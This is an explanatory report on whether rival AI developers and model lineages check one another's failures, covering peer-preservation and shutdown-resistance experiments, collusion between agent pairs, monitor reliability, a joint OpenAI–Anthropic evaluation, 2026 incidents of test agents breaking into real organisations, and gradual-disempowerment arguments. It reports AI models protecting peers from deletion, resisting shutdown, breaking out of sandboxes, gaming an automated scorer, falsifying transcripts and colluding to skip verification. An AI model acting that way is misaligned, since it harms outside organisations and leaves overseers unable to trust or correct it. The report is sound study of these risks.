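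But these peers existed only as names in files. No Claude model was running when Gemini 3 Pro decided what to do about a "Claude" agent, so no peer could ask for help, offer a favour in return or refuse to join in. The experiment shows one model sparing another without giving anything up, which is very different from two lineages reaching an agreement.

In the labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues, by contrast, Claude models shielded Claude's ethical refusals from training far more often than other developers' models did. None of those models had read about a trusted colleague. Lineage may therefore matter more when a model has a stake in another's values than when it has read that the two got on well.

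### Loyalty, role-play or obedience?

Critics suspect that the staging produced the result. Some think the models recognised a simulation, according to an Axios report cited in AnIntent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*. Potter replied that her group had "never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation." Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute, who was not involved in the research, called the idea of model solidarity "a bit too anthropomorphic" (AI News, *AI models lie, cheat and steal to protect other models*, 2026). Song told Kahn that her team didn't know the cause. The models might be playing a role, repeating patterns from their training data, or applying a rule against harming people too widely.

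The memory file is a weak point in the design. The system prompt included a request to read the file, which contained only the peer's record, so a model could reasonably conclude that the record was meant to affect its work. In a later test with Gemini CLI, a tool that companies use to run agents, the researchers put the same text in a file that the tool loads automatically. In one published run, Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the company's transfer rule by saving its peer's weights, but it openly told the user and cited the file as a "foundational mandate". It seems to have believed that it was following another instruction.

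The deletion task is also ambiguous. It includes a company instruction to clear the disk, but no rule against copying files first. A careful administrator might well back up a unique 765-gigabyte file before erasing it. Gemini 3 Pro reportedly moved its own weights in about 92% of deletion runs with no peer involved, which fits either self-preservation or a habit of making backups. The transfer task is better evidence because its notice allows only files updated in 2025 or later. The follow-up study adds policies stating that the company no longer needs the files, and user instructions not to move them.

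Prompt wording strongly affects the results of related experiments. Google DeepMind reported in March 2026 that models' efforts to prevent their own shutdown came largely from prompts stressing the importance of their goal, and almost vanished without such wording. Song said her prompts contained none of it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) found that resistance varied with the strength, clarity and position of the instruction to allow shutdown, but some models still interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs after an explicit instruction not to. Clearer prompts therefore help, but they are not a reliable way to make an AI auditor honest.

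### What happened when others repeated it

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on LessWrong, repeated the original tests on five of the models, with 50 runs per condition. In most scenarios the models again protected peers, and protected trusted peers more. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original. The rates for Gemini 3 Flash, whose 99.7% was the most striking original result, differed by more than 20 points. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, possibly because Google had changed the model. So the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but the 99.7% shouldn't be treated as a stable property of the model.

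The replication's most useful test replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the protection given to humans and AIs didn't differ significantly. This counts against the idea that the models were siding with AIs against people. They may be lenient towards anyone who would suffer from an honest report, which would be less sinister but would still make them bad auditors.

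In the follow-up study by Potter and Song's group, models had room to save either the AI peer's weights or a human colleague's files, but not both. In some runs, they made room for both by moving a company backup. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to delete the company's archive of customer transactions.

Yang ran a separate experiment with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3, reported in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*. Knowing of a peer raised the rate at which GPT-4o resisted its own shutdown from 1% to 43%, and raised Gemini 3 Flash's rate from 2% to 83%. But the models differed in how they responded. Some overrode the shutdown, some openly refused, and some fully complied. This variety helps mutual policing, because a lineage that follows instructions can expose a peer that the others would protect.

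### When two live models check each other

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of running models. Two agents each inspect a piece of software, then accept or reject the other's work. Under the rules, an agent may accept only after reading its partner's complete log, but the message channel is far too small to carry the log, so an honest agent should always reject. But accepting usually earns a reward, because the reward depends on correctly judging whether the work was sound. Cahyono counts a pair as colluding when both accept anyway.

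He tested 15 pairs each of GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite agents that had already begun to collude. After he told them that the reward had stopped, they still colluded in 56%, 100% and 97% of later rounds, respectively. He then replaced one agent in each pair with a newcomer that had no memory of the game. Without a reward, the newcomers never accepted unverified work, even though their partners usually did. One GPT-6-Luna newcomer quoted the rule and pointed out that it had received only a summary.

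This is among the clearer cases of one model refusing to go along with another's misconduct, but the refusal didn't last when there was something to gain. When Cahyono brought in newcomers from a different lineage and left the reward in place, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. In all six pairings, it returned more often than it formed between two fresh agents of the same models. It returned faster with some lineages than others. Pairs of GPT-6-Luna and Gemini colluded again in only 13 of 30 runs, whereas DeepSeek newcomers joined in quickly.

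The word "collusion" makes this behaviour sound worse than it was. The rule was impossible to satisfy, and the agents were skipping a formality on work that was often sound, not covering for bad work. When Cahyono made room for the full logs and planted faulty work, the colluding agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

Cahyono also cites two earlier findings that bear on the number of lineages, and both give Drexler some support. Models from the same family more often settle on the same choice when they can't communicate, and adding sellers to a simulated market reduces collusion between language models, though not steadily.

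### Rewarding reports, and believing them

If incentives can lead a newcomer to collude, they might also lead it to stop. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes whistleblower agents that earn rewards for detecting and reporting misconduct. Some would work alongside the agents they watch and earn a bounty for each report. Others would only observe, so they wouldn't share in the colluders' gains. Even imperfect reports can deter collusion because they raise the risk of being caught.

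False alarms could still far outnumber true ones. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are misconduct, and a monitor flags 90% of the misconduct and 5% of everything else. It would flag 90 bad actions and 4,995 innocent ones, so fewer than 2% of its reports would be right. If people investigated only the actions that two such monitors both flagged, and the monitors erred independently, they would investigate 81 bad actions and about 250 innocent ones, so nearly a quarter of the reports would be right. A monitor from a second lineage could therefore be valuable even if neither monitor was very good, though much of this benefit would be lost if the two made the same errors.

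A misaligned monitor could also accuse an innocent rival. People can check some accusations themselves, as when an engineer confirms a reported flaw in a program, but they can't easily check a claim that a rival has secret goals. Mutual policing should therefore work better against sabotage and break-ins than against hidden intentions.

### Do these findings carry over to more capable systems?

In the replication, larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family generally protected peers less. They may have learned their safety training better. They may also be better at recognising a test, in which case the tendency could be just as strong outside one. More reasoning increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In 99% of Kimi K2.5's misaligned runs, its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and then justified the behaviour. Developers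 can catch that kind of misconduct by reading the reasoning, as long as models keep writing down what they are doing.

Whether today's models report their colleagues or treat them leniently doesn't test Yudkowsky's argument, which concerns systems that can verify one another's promises. Drexler's argument is easier to test, since people can change the conditions he lists. For instance, wiping both agents' memory ended collusion in all 45 of Cahyono's pairs. But agents that remember one another and talk freely are more useful, and companies are already building teams of agents to work together. Limits on communication also have to work when agents try to get round them. In the July attack on Hugging Face, according to the replication, OpenAI's agents had set up their own message board.

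## Have rival developers exposed one another's failures so far?

AI developers could catch one another's mistakes even if their models don't reliably report one another's failures. A developer has a commercial reason to look for a rival's faults, and it has the staff and tools to find them. In 2025 two rivals agreed to look for each other's faults and did so. In 2026 AI agents from four developers broke into real organisations, so there were plenty of failures for rivals to find.

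### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its in-house misalignment tests on the other's public models. Both published their findings on August 27 in what OpenAI (2025) called a "first-of-its-kind joint evaluation".

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, in which Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A version of Opus 4 without safety training played the user in about 1,250 long conversations. Ordinary Opus 4 then scored the results, usually without being told which model it was judging. The scenarios gave models chances to help with crimes, flatter deluded users, act to preserve themselves or leak an employer's secrets to the press.

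No model from OpenAI or Anthropic turned out to be "egregiously misaligned". Overall, o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with plainly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack, than the testers had expected, and often did so when simply asked. Every model except o3, including Anthropic's, flattered users to some degree. The judge was a Claude model, and AI judges tend to favor models that resemble them, so its good marks for o3 are fairly credible, while its bad marks for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 deserve more caution. The researchers also reviewed conversations themselves, which partly addresses this concern.

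OpenAI's tests also had mixed results. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates of scheming in OpenAI's staged scenarios, and that the average rate across all the systems was below 25%. Claude models did well at obeying the higher-ranking instruction when two conflicted.

Anthropic and OpenAI each found faults in the other's models and published them. But both had agreed to the exercise, and they shared their results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. Each tested the other's models through the public developer interface, with some safety filters relaxed so that the tests could run. Anthropic couldn't read the OpenAI models' private reasoning, left out o3-pro because it didn't work with Anthropic's tools, and didn't attempt precise numerical comparisons.

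The companies called the exercise a pilot, and it's not clear that they ever repeated it. When Anthropic published its own incidents a year later, it urged other developers to search their records and didn't mention another round of cross-testing. A company can test a rival's public models without an agreement, as Anthropic did when it put 16 models through its blackmail scenarios, but it can't test a rival's unreleased models this way.

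### Who caught the attack on Hugging Face?

OpenAI had several chances to catch its agents before they attacked anyone. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board on May 26 and agents reaching the internet without permission around the same time. On June 27, a security alert led staff to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using such a board, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. On July 5, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They shut it down, fixed the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests on July 7. Within a day, agents had found another way onto the internet.

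The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On July 16, Hugging Face publicly reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it did not know whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, after agents had attacked the company's own systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face had told the public about the attack three days after it ended. The public learned whose agents were responsible five days later, when OpenAI announced its responsibility on July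 21.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but the outside investigators it invited did not check the claims in its report.

No rival developer is publicly known to have helped detect the attack, but a rival's model helped analyze it afterwards. Hugging Face needed to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

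This is the clearest case in 2026 of one lineage helping people deal with an attack by another. GLM was far from the frontier, so a follower can evidently be useful for studying an attack, when it doesn't have to counter an active opponent. But Z.ai had only published a model that Hugging Face was free to use. It hadn't monitored OpenAI or stepped in to help. Anthropic was much closer to OpenAI in capability, but its models were of no use here because their safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. A single developer could have given the same help by offering security teams a less restricted model.

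### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI let outsiders examine the attack, but not rival developers. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

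A mistake in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and these agents looked for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task but still joined in. Some also risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the group.

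The agents cooperated to a striking degree, but every one of them ran on an OpenAI model. The incident is a warning about many agents from one model family acting together. It leaves open whether a Claude or Gemini agent on the same message board would have joined in, refused or reported it.

METR's investigation had tight limits, most of which METR discloses. OpenAI chose the period, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts were from July 7 or later. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or the company's response. OpenAI could also remove anything that wasn't public, though METR says it noted in the report any removal important to the conclusions. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications by the agents.

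METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It relied on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read most of the material. If those agents ran on OpenAI's models, as the credits suggest, METR was partly using OpenAI's models to investigate OpenAI's models, and they may have missed things that another developer's models would have caught. METR also admits that, while editing its report, it considered that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again.

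An evaluator with no product to sell is probably more trustworthy than a rival, but it still depends on the developer for access. METR wants later investigations to trace such behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

### The other developers' breaches

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on July 23 and reviewed 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found six runs in which Claude models had broken into three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic notified the victims on July 27 and published its account on July 30.

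The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by then hadn't noticed anything. A public software registry had automatically removed one model's malicious upload after about an hour, but apparently nobody had traced it to Anthropic. In a follow-up letter to the company, US Rep. Casar's office pointed out that the first breach had gone undetected for about three months. The office found nothing in Anthropic's answers to suggest that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

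On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that independently tests frontier models, reported another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic says the institute had given the model internet access deliberately, whereas access in the three earlier incidents was a mistake.

The press revealed Meta's breach. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing unnamed sources, that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company and changed its internal systems. Meta then confirmed the incident, according to Fortune (2026). Huo (2026) called Meta's statement very brief and vague in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. Meta didn't name the victim, and it is unclear when the breach happened or who first noticed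 it.

The programmer Simon Willison, who keeps a running log of such incidents, relays a news report that Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May (Willison 2026). Google confirmed this more than two months later, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed their own incidents.

| Whose agents | When | Who noticed | When the public learned | Rival's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | The victim | July 16; OpenAI named July 21 | Z.ai's model analysed the attack |
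| Anthropic's, at three organisations | From April | Anthropic | July 30 | OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search |
| Anthropic's, in a UK government test | – | The tester | August 4 | None known |
| Meta's, at one company | – | – | August 5 | None known |
| Google's, at three companies | May | – | After August 5 | None known |

Dashes mark details that the public accounts leave unclear. The column for who noticed lists no rival developers. OpenAI's later failures fit this pattern. OpenAI disclosed them itself, and METR and Redwood found the weaknesses in its monitoring.

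### One contractor, several lineages

The breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google all happened during tests involving Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for developers. OpenAI also had an incident involving Irregular. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI said this was separate from the Hugging Face attack. So four rival developers with separate model lineages had incidents connected to one contractor.

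In a statement quoted by Willison, Meta said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given its model internet access. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said that both companies could have caught it, for example by checking the connections before the tests or watching the logs during them. Claude's instructions had said it was in a simulation with no internet access.

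The use of a shared contractor explains how several models got onto the internet, but not what they did there. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were doing the hacking exercise they had been set. That defence is reasonable for the early part of each run, but weaker for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that its plan would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was not on the real internet. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic later described what its audits had missed as "misalignment".

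The attack on Hugging Face began differently, because OpenAI's agents found their own way out, but they had faced similar pressure. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude also looked elsewhere after it had trouble reaching its intended target. Both companies' models tended to go out of bounds rather than give up when they couldn't finish a task.

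OpenAI found a likely reason in its training records. During one run that helped produce the main model behind the attack, it had rewarded some attempts to probe systems outside the task, and such attempts became more common as training continued. Anthropic has since said it is trying to remove training tasks that encourage misaligned behaviour. It has also added a test that it says directly targets the behaviours in its incidents, using a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. If developers everywhere reward models for finishing long tasks by almost any means, that shared cause is more worrying than Irregular, because changing contractors won't remove it.

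The timing of the disclosures is weaker evidence of a common fault than it seems. They clustered after July 21 partly because one company's announcement led others to search for breaches or reporters to ask questions. The known breaches were spread from April to July. Silence from other developers is also weak evidence that they had no breaches, since Anthropic would have appeared to have a clean record until it searched.

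### Did rivals help indirectly?

Rivals may have helped expose one another's failures, even though none of them discovered another's directly. The best evidence is Anthropic's search for breaches, which it says it began in response to OpenAI's disclosure of a failure of its own. Without that example, Anthropic's breaches might have stayed hidden much longer.

However, Anthropic learned what to look for because another company's agents had carried out a real attack on Hugging Face. If there had been only one developer, it would have had no rival's example to learn from, but there would also have been no second company's agents breaking into systems. A rule requiring developers to review their test records, or an independent body that collected incident reports, could have prompted the same search without a rival's accident.

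Rivalry might also push companies to be more open. OpenAI had little choice but to disclose, since Hugging Face had already gone to the police and had evidence pointing to OpenAI's servers. Anthropic had more freedom to keep quiet, because the victims it had reached hadn't noticed, yet it published within a week of starting its search. Competition may have made this easier, since a company that discloses second can compare itself with the first. Anthropic's post praises OpenAI for publishing, then lists how its own incidents differed, mostly to Anthropic's advantage. But the same pressure did not get Meta to speak before a reporter had the story, and Google took longer.

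Comparison may have had some effect on what the companies did next, none of which required them to inspect each other. Anthropic introduced new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. ITPro noted that Anthropic was still planning an independent review by METR when OpenAI had already published one. Anthropic has also publicly released some of its alignment tests, so one developer's methods can be used to find faults in another's models.

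Employees who move between companies could pass on warnings, but no public account credits such an employee with exposing any of these breaches. The Meta story cited "people familiar with the matter", who might have worked for Meta, Irregular or somewhere else.

A rival's main obstacle is that it can't see where these failures happen. The model most responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and one of Anthropic's three was an internal research model. Even for public models, the cross-tests were probably too small to catch something this rare. Anthropic found 6 bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 1,250 conversations like those in the 2025 exercise would have had about a 5% chance of including one. The comparison is rough, because the 2025 testers were deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour and the 2026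 breaches depended on a faulty set-up. To do much better, a rival would need access to unreleased models and to the records of how they were trained and tested, which are among the things developers most want to keep from each other.

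## Can competition among many systems harm humanity without any takeover?

Some researchers think competition could make people lose control of their future even if no lineage is misaligned, a case in which the formulas so far put the risk at zero. In their view, a stable balance among AI systems could protect the systems from one another and still leave people with no say. Rivals can expose a break-in or a falsified report because somebody has broken a rule, but they would find much less to expose if every system did what its owner asked.

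### Companies that stop needing people

The AI researcher Andrew Critch told an early version of this story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Software companies sell assistants that can manage a business. Managers hand over more of their work to them, and companies that don't automate fall behind. The most automated companies make deals fastest with one another, so they begin to trade mainly among themselves. They form a "production web" that needs nothing from other companies and sells people many cheap goods. Governments can't follow what the companies are doing, and low prices make it hard to prove harm in court. By the time everyone agrees that the companies threaten human survival, their facilities are too well defended, and too many people depend on them, for anyone to shut them down. Production eventually uses up things that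 people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies. Those countries boom, and stricter ones must follow or lose influence. The ending stays the same because another company takes the place of any that holds back. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that continues no matter who carries out each step, so aligning or shutting down one company might not stop it.

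The more a company's consideration for people slows its growth, the faster ruthless competitors would push it out. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and one reinvests everything and grows by 20% a year. If the other spends a little on human interests and grows by 19%, it still makes up about 30% of their combined size after a century. If it instead waits for people to approve its decisions and grows by only 10%, its share falls to about 1% in 50 years.

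Critics think a company loses little competitiveness by having its AI serve its shareholders. It can automate, trade and invest as hard as any rival, then give the proceeds to those shareholders. It's unclear why its AI chief executive would keep building factories while the shareholders ran out of air. If the AI valued production for its own sake, that would be ordinary misalignment, which the earlier calculations cover.

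Defenders of the story answer that oversight slows companies down. A board that regularly meets its AI chief executive notices the delay and tells the AI to act alone more often. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but whichever stops first puts its own company at a disadvantage. The AI follows instructions throughout, yet its decisions drift away from what the board would have chosen. This is a believable way for people to lose control of companies, but it doesn't fully explain why the companies would let their owners suffocate.

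### Selection among AI systems

Competition might also change the systems themselves. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection can work on AI systems because, like living things, they compete and differ from one another. Among living things, it usually favors selfish species over those that help other species, so he expects the most successful AI agents to have undesirable traits. Developers build new models from successful old ones and customers abandon the rest, so traits that help a model spread should become more common.

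*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's argument, calls traits "selfish" if they expand AIs' influence at people's expense, whatever the AI's motive. One of its examples is an AI that helps people build systems that are more intelligent but harder to interpret. Those people get the help they asked for, but it leaves everyone with less control.

Even a small advantage can spread a trait widely. If 1% of systems have a trait that makes people copy them 10% more often in each generation, about half of all systems will have it after 48 generations. That would take 12 years if a generation lasted three months, but less than a year if it lasted a week.

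People do much of the selecting among AI systems, though, and they can select for obedience, as farmers have done with livestock for thousands of years. A company will soon stop using an AI that steals from it. So the main worry is traits that harm people other than the buyer, or that buyers can't see.

### States and economies that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a version that requires neither selfish AIs nor a production web. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. About 60% of American national output pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments also have a reason not to ruin their citizens, because they depend on them for taxes and soldiers.

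As AI takes over the work, people lose their wages and, with them, much of their power as customers. Strikes also stop hurting employers. Kulveit and colleagues compare the resulting governments to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would be similarly free to ignore the public. It might also have AI police and soldiers that would carry out orders humans might refuse.

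They distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people may grow richer while their share of power shrinks. After 50 years, the company growing at 10% in the example above would be more than a hundred times its original size but tiny compared with its rival. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The shift from relative to absolute disempowerment could be hard to anticipate. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete, so good wages would be poor evidence that people were still in control.

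Companies can influence the governments that might otherwise restrain them, and the voters who might restrain those governments. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would rely on the state for that income even though it no longer depended on them.

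| | Critch | Hendrycks | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What competes | Companies, and countries that want to attract them | AI systems | Companies, states and cultural products |
| What wins | Faster production | Traits that spread AIs' influence | Less reliance on people |
| How people lose | Automated companies use up what people need | AIs gain influence that people can't take back | Institutions no longer need people, so they stop serving them |
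| Need AIs be misaligned at the start? | Disputed | No, selection makes them so | No |

The three accounts imply different remedies. Aligning each system better would help most against the process Hendrycks describes, if developers could restore alignment faster than selection weakened it. It would help least against the process in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where every system may be following its instructions.

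Estimates of how likely any of this is rest on judgment. In a 2024 estimate that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that led to extinction, in addition to the other risks from AI. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. The causal stories make such an outcome conceivable, but they don't support an estimate nearly that precise.

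### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. People facing the loss of their livelihoods could organise, strike or elect governments that restrict AI. He expects the mere anticipation of very advanced AI to cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", perhaps before the technology arrives.

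This is a fair objection to any forecast of smooth decline. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mainly to explain why it might fail. Timing matters because a strike works only while employers need workers. And if one country alone gives up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. Jedlička argues that the future could unfold in more ways than these scenarios allow, but he doesn't promise that conflict would end well.

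Other papers look at how people might give up control without a struggle. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that once AI systems allocate resources, institutions will see human deliberation as a slow and expensive step and remove it, and that more careful attention to neglected problems wouldn't be enough to prevent this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models, connects the process to individual users. If people working with AI produce work that doesn't reflect their own values, but do it more cheaply than people working alone, they could win more business, and important work could drift away from human values.

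*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the same end state can arise without competition. It considers a single agent that has no misaligned final goal and must take account of people's welfare. People's power to override the agent is an obstacle to its plans, whatever they are, and weakening that power may incur only a small penalty under a welfare measure. The agent's best strategy can then be to leave people formally in charge but unable to stop it. This argument concerns an idealised agent, so it doesn't show that a single system would be as likely as a competitive market to disempower people. But it does mean that reducing the number of lineages to one wouldn't necessarily remove the danger.

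### Can competition preserve good values?

Beren Millidge, in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, questioned the common fear that competition would strip AI systems of every value except growth. Plankton compete intensely in an ocean that is mostly the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the others, because when one becomes very common, others gain by evolving to counter it. Human kindness also came out of fierce competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. Anger helped cooperation by making people punish cheats. A society of AIs might develop similar values for similar reasons.

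Millidge thinks this happens only under certain conditions. Many agents must have roughly equal power and gain from trade. They also need to communicate well, remember past dealings and have reason to guard against cheating. They must also be unable to calculate the best move in every situation, which is why people rely on general rules such as not stealing.

AIs might not meet these conditions. One system could become stronger than all the others combined, or a system could have a single goal and little reason to trade. A very capable one might work out exactly when cheating would benefit it. AIs could also merge. Human empires stop growing partly because generals and officials pursue their own interests, but an AI could use copies of itself in those roles. Millidge therefore accepts that a world with many AIs may eventually have only one.

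In the discussion of the talk, a commenter could easily imagine machines having trust, reputation and even play among themselves, but saw no good reason to expect them to include humans. Corporations also have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another commenter distinguished caring about a friend from cooperating for advantage, since an AI that cooperated only for advantage would betray its partners as soon as circumstances changed. A third pointed out that people developed kindness towards others of similar power, and that their treatment of other animals is not encouraging.

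In a reply that is apparently his own, Millidge concedes that cooperation among AIs doesn't have to include humans. This matters because people would fail his first condition, roughly equal power. He suggests connecting human brains to AI systems so that people can take part, but the technology for that doesn't exist yet. He also suggests aligning as many AIs as possible, so that they would band together against the others. That would help people who had no bargaining power of their own, as long as the other AIs weren't slowly outcompeting the aligned ones.

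The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up that last problem in *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk about the long-term balance of power after AGI. He argues that even if developers solve alignment, good values may lose to "locust-like" ones aimed only at growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. A commenter replied that defense has about an 80% chance of having the advantage in space, so letting such values compete freely would lose only about 20% of the future's value on average. The reply also matters outside space, because a group with a shrinking share of resources is in much less danger if faster-growing rivals can't take what it already has.

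### What does the number of lineages contribute?

Critch suggests that factories that build more factories are more likely to cover the Earth when several powers compete, because competition favors whoever produces fastest. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to Critch's concept, recommends focusing less on particular firms and more on the structure of the whole market, including monopolies, regulation and unions. The three or four developers that build frontier models are only a small part of that market, and the pressure to remove people comes from competition among all the companies and governments that use those models.

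Suppose there were only one lineage, running as millions of copies for rival owners. A shipping company would still lose business to a competitor that used the same model with fewer human checks. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe would continue almost unchanged. Selection among the AIs would be weaker, because copies with the same weights vary less. But owners would give the copies different instructions, memories and powers, then imitate whichever arrangement earned the most, and they could do this every week without waiting for a new model.

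Different developers' models do not evolve entirely separately, because a trait that spreads well can pass from one developer's models to another's. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile and occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. People posted their conversations with it, and these posts entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that only a few lines of prompting brought out similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1.

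A sole developer could build a requirement for human approval into every copy of its AI, and customers would have no other supplier. Once there is a second developer, customers can switch to whichever is less strict, unless the two agree on a common rule. Three or four large developers could plausibly make such an agreement, though competition law might hinder it. A large number of developers couldn't maintain one through promises alone. If each independently has a 99% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is about 97% for three developers and almost zero for a thousand.

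The agreement would also have to cover developers behind the frontier. Open-weight models trail the frontier by only about four months, and many businesses would accept an older model to avoid waiting for human approval. A law that bound the companies using AI could solve this problem regardless of how many lineages there are, but countries would still be tempted to relax it to attract business.

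A sole developer might not use its power this way, since it would earn more as its customers automated more. Its government might also want the economic growth. But competing developers would probably make AI cheaper and better sooner, which would leave people less time to act while employers and governments still need them.

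## Which proposals try to get the checks without the race?

Most people on both sides of this debate want developers to check one another without racing. Their proposals range from merging all projects into one to keeping many and building better defenses. To compare these proposals, it helps to ask how many model lineages would remain, who could stop a dangerous training run, who could inspect whom, and what would happen if one party defected.

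### One Western project

In *Should there be just one western AGI project*, Hadshar and Davidson compare a single Western project with several on racing, security and the concentration of power.

A merger would remove the rivalry between Western companies, but this might matter less than it seems, because teams inside one project can still race each other and a government could restrain separate companies by regulating them. A merger would also end some useful rivalry, since competitors have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems, to publish safety research so that they look responsible, and to build safer products if buyers can tell the difference.

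Merging the American projects could either ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling American chips to go faster now might lengthen the American lead and allow a longer pause later. But China might merge its own projects in response, perhaps more efficiently than the Americans. It might also try to hold the Americans back, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to pause even with a long lead.

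A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help in defending them. It would also be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it earlier and try harder. Some of the exposure grows with the number of staff and buildings, so a very large project could be harder to protect than several small ones. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to do more to keep stolen models away from minor groups than from China, which has the means to steal them and would have a stronger motive.

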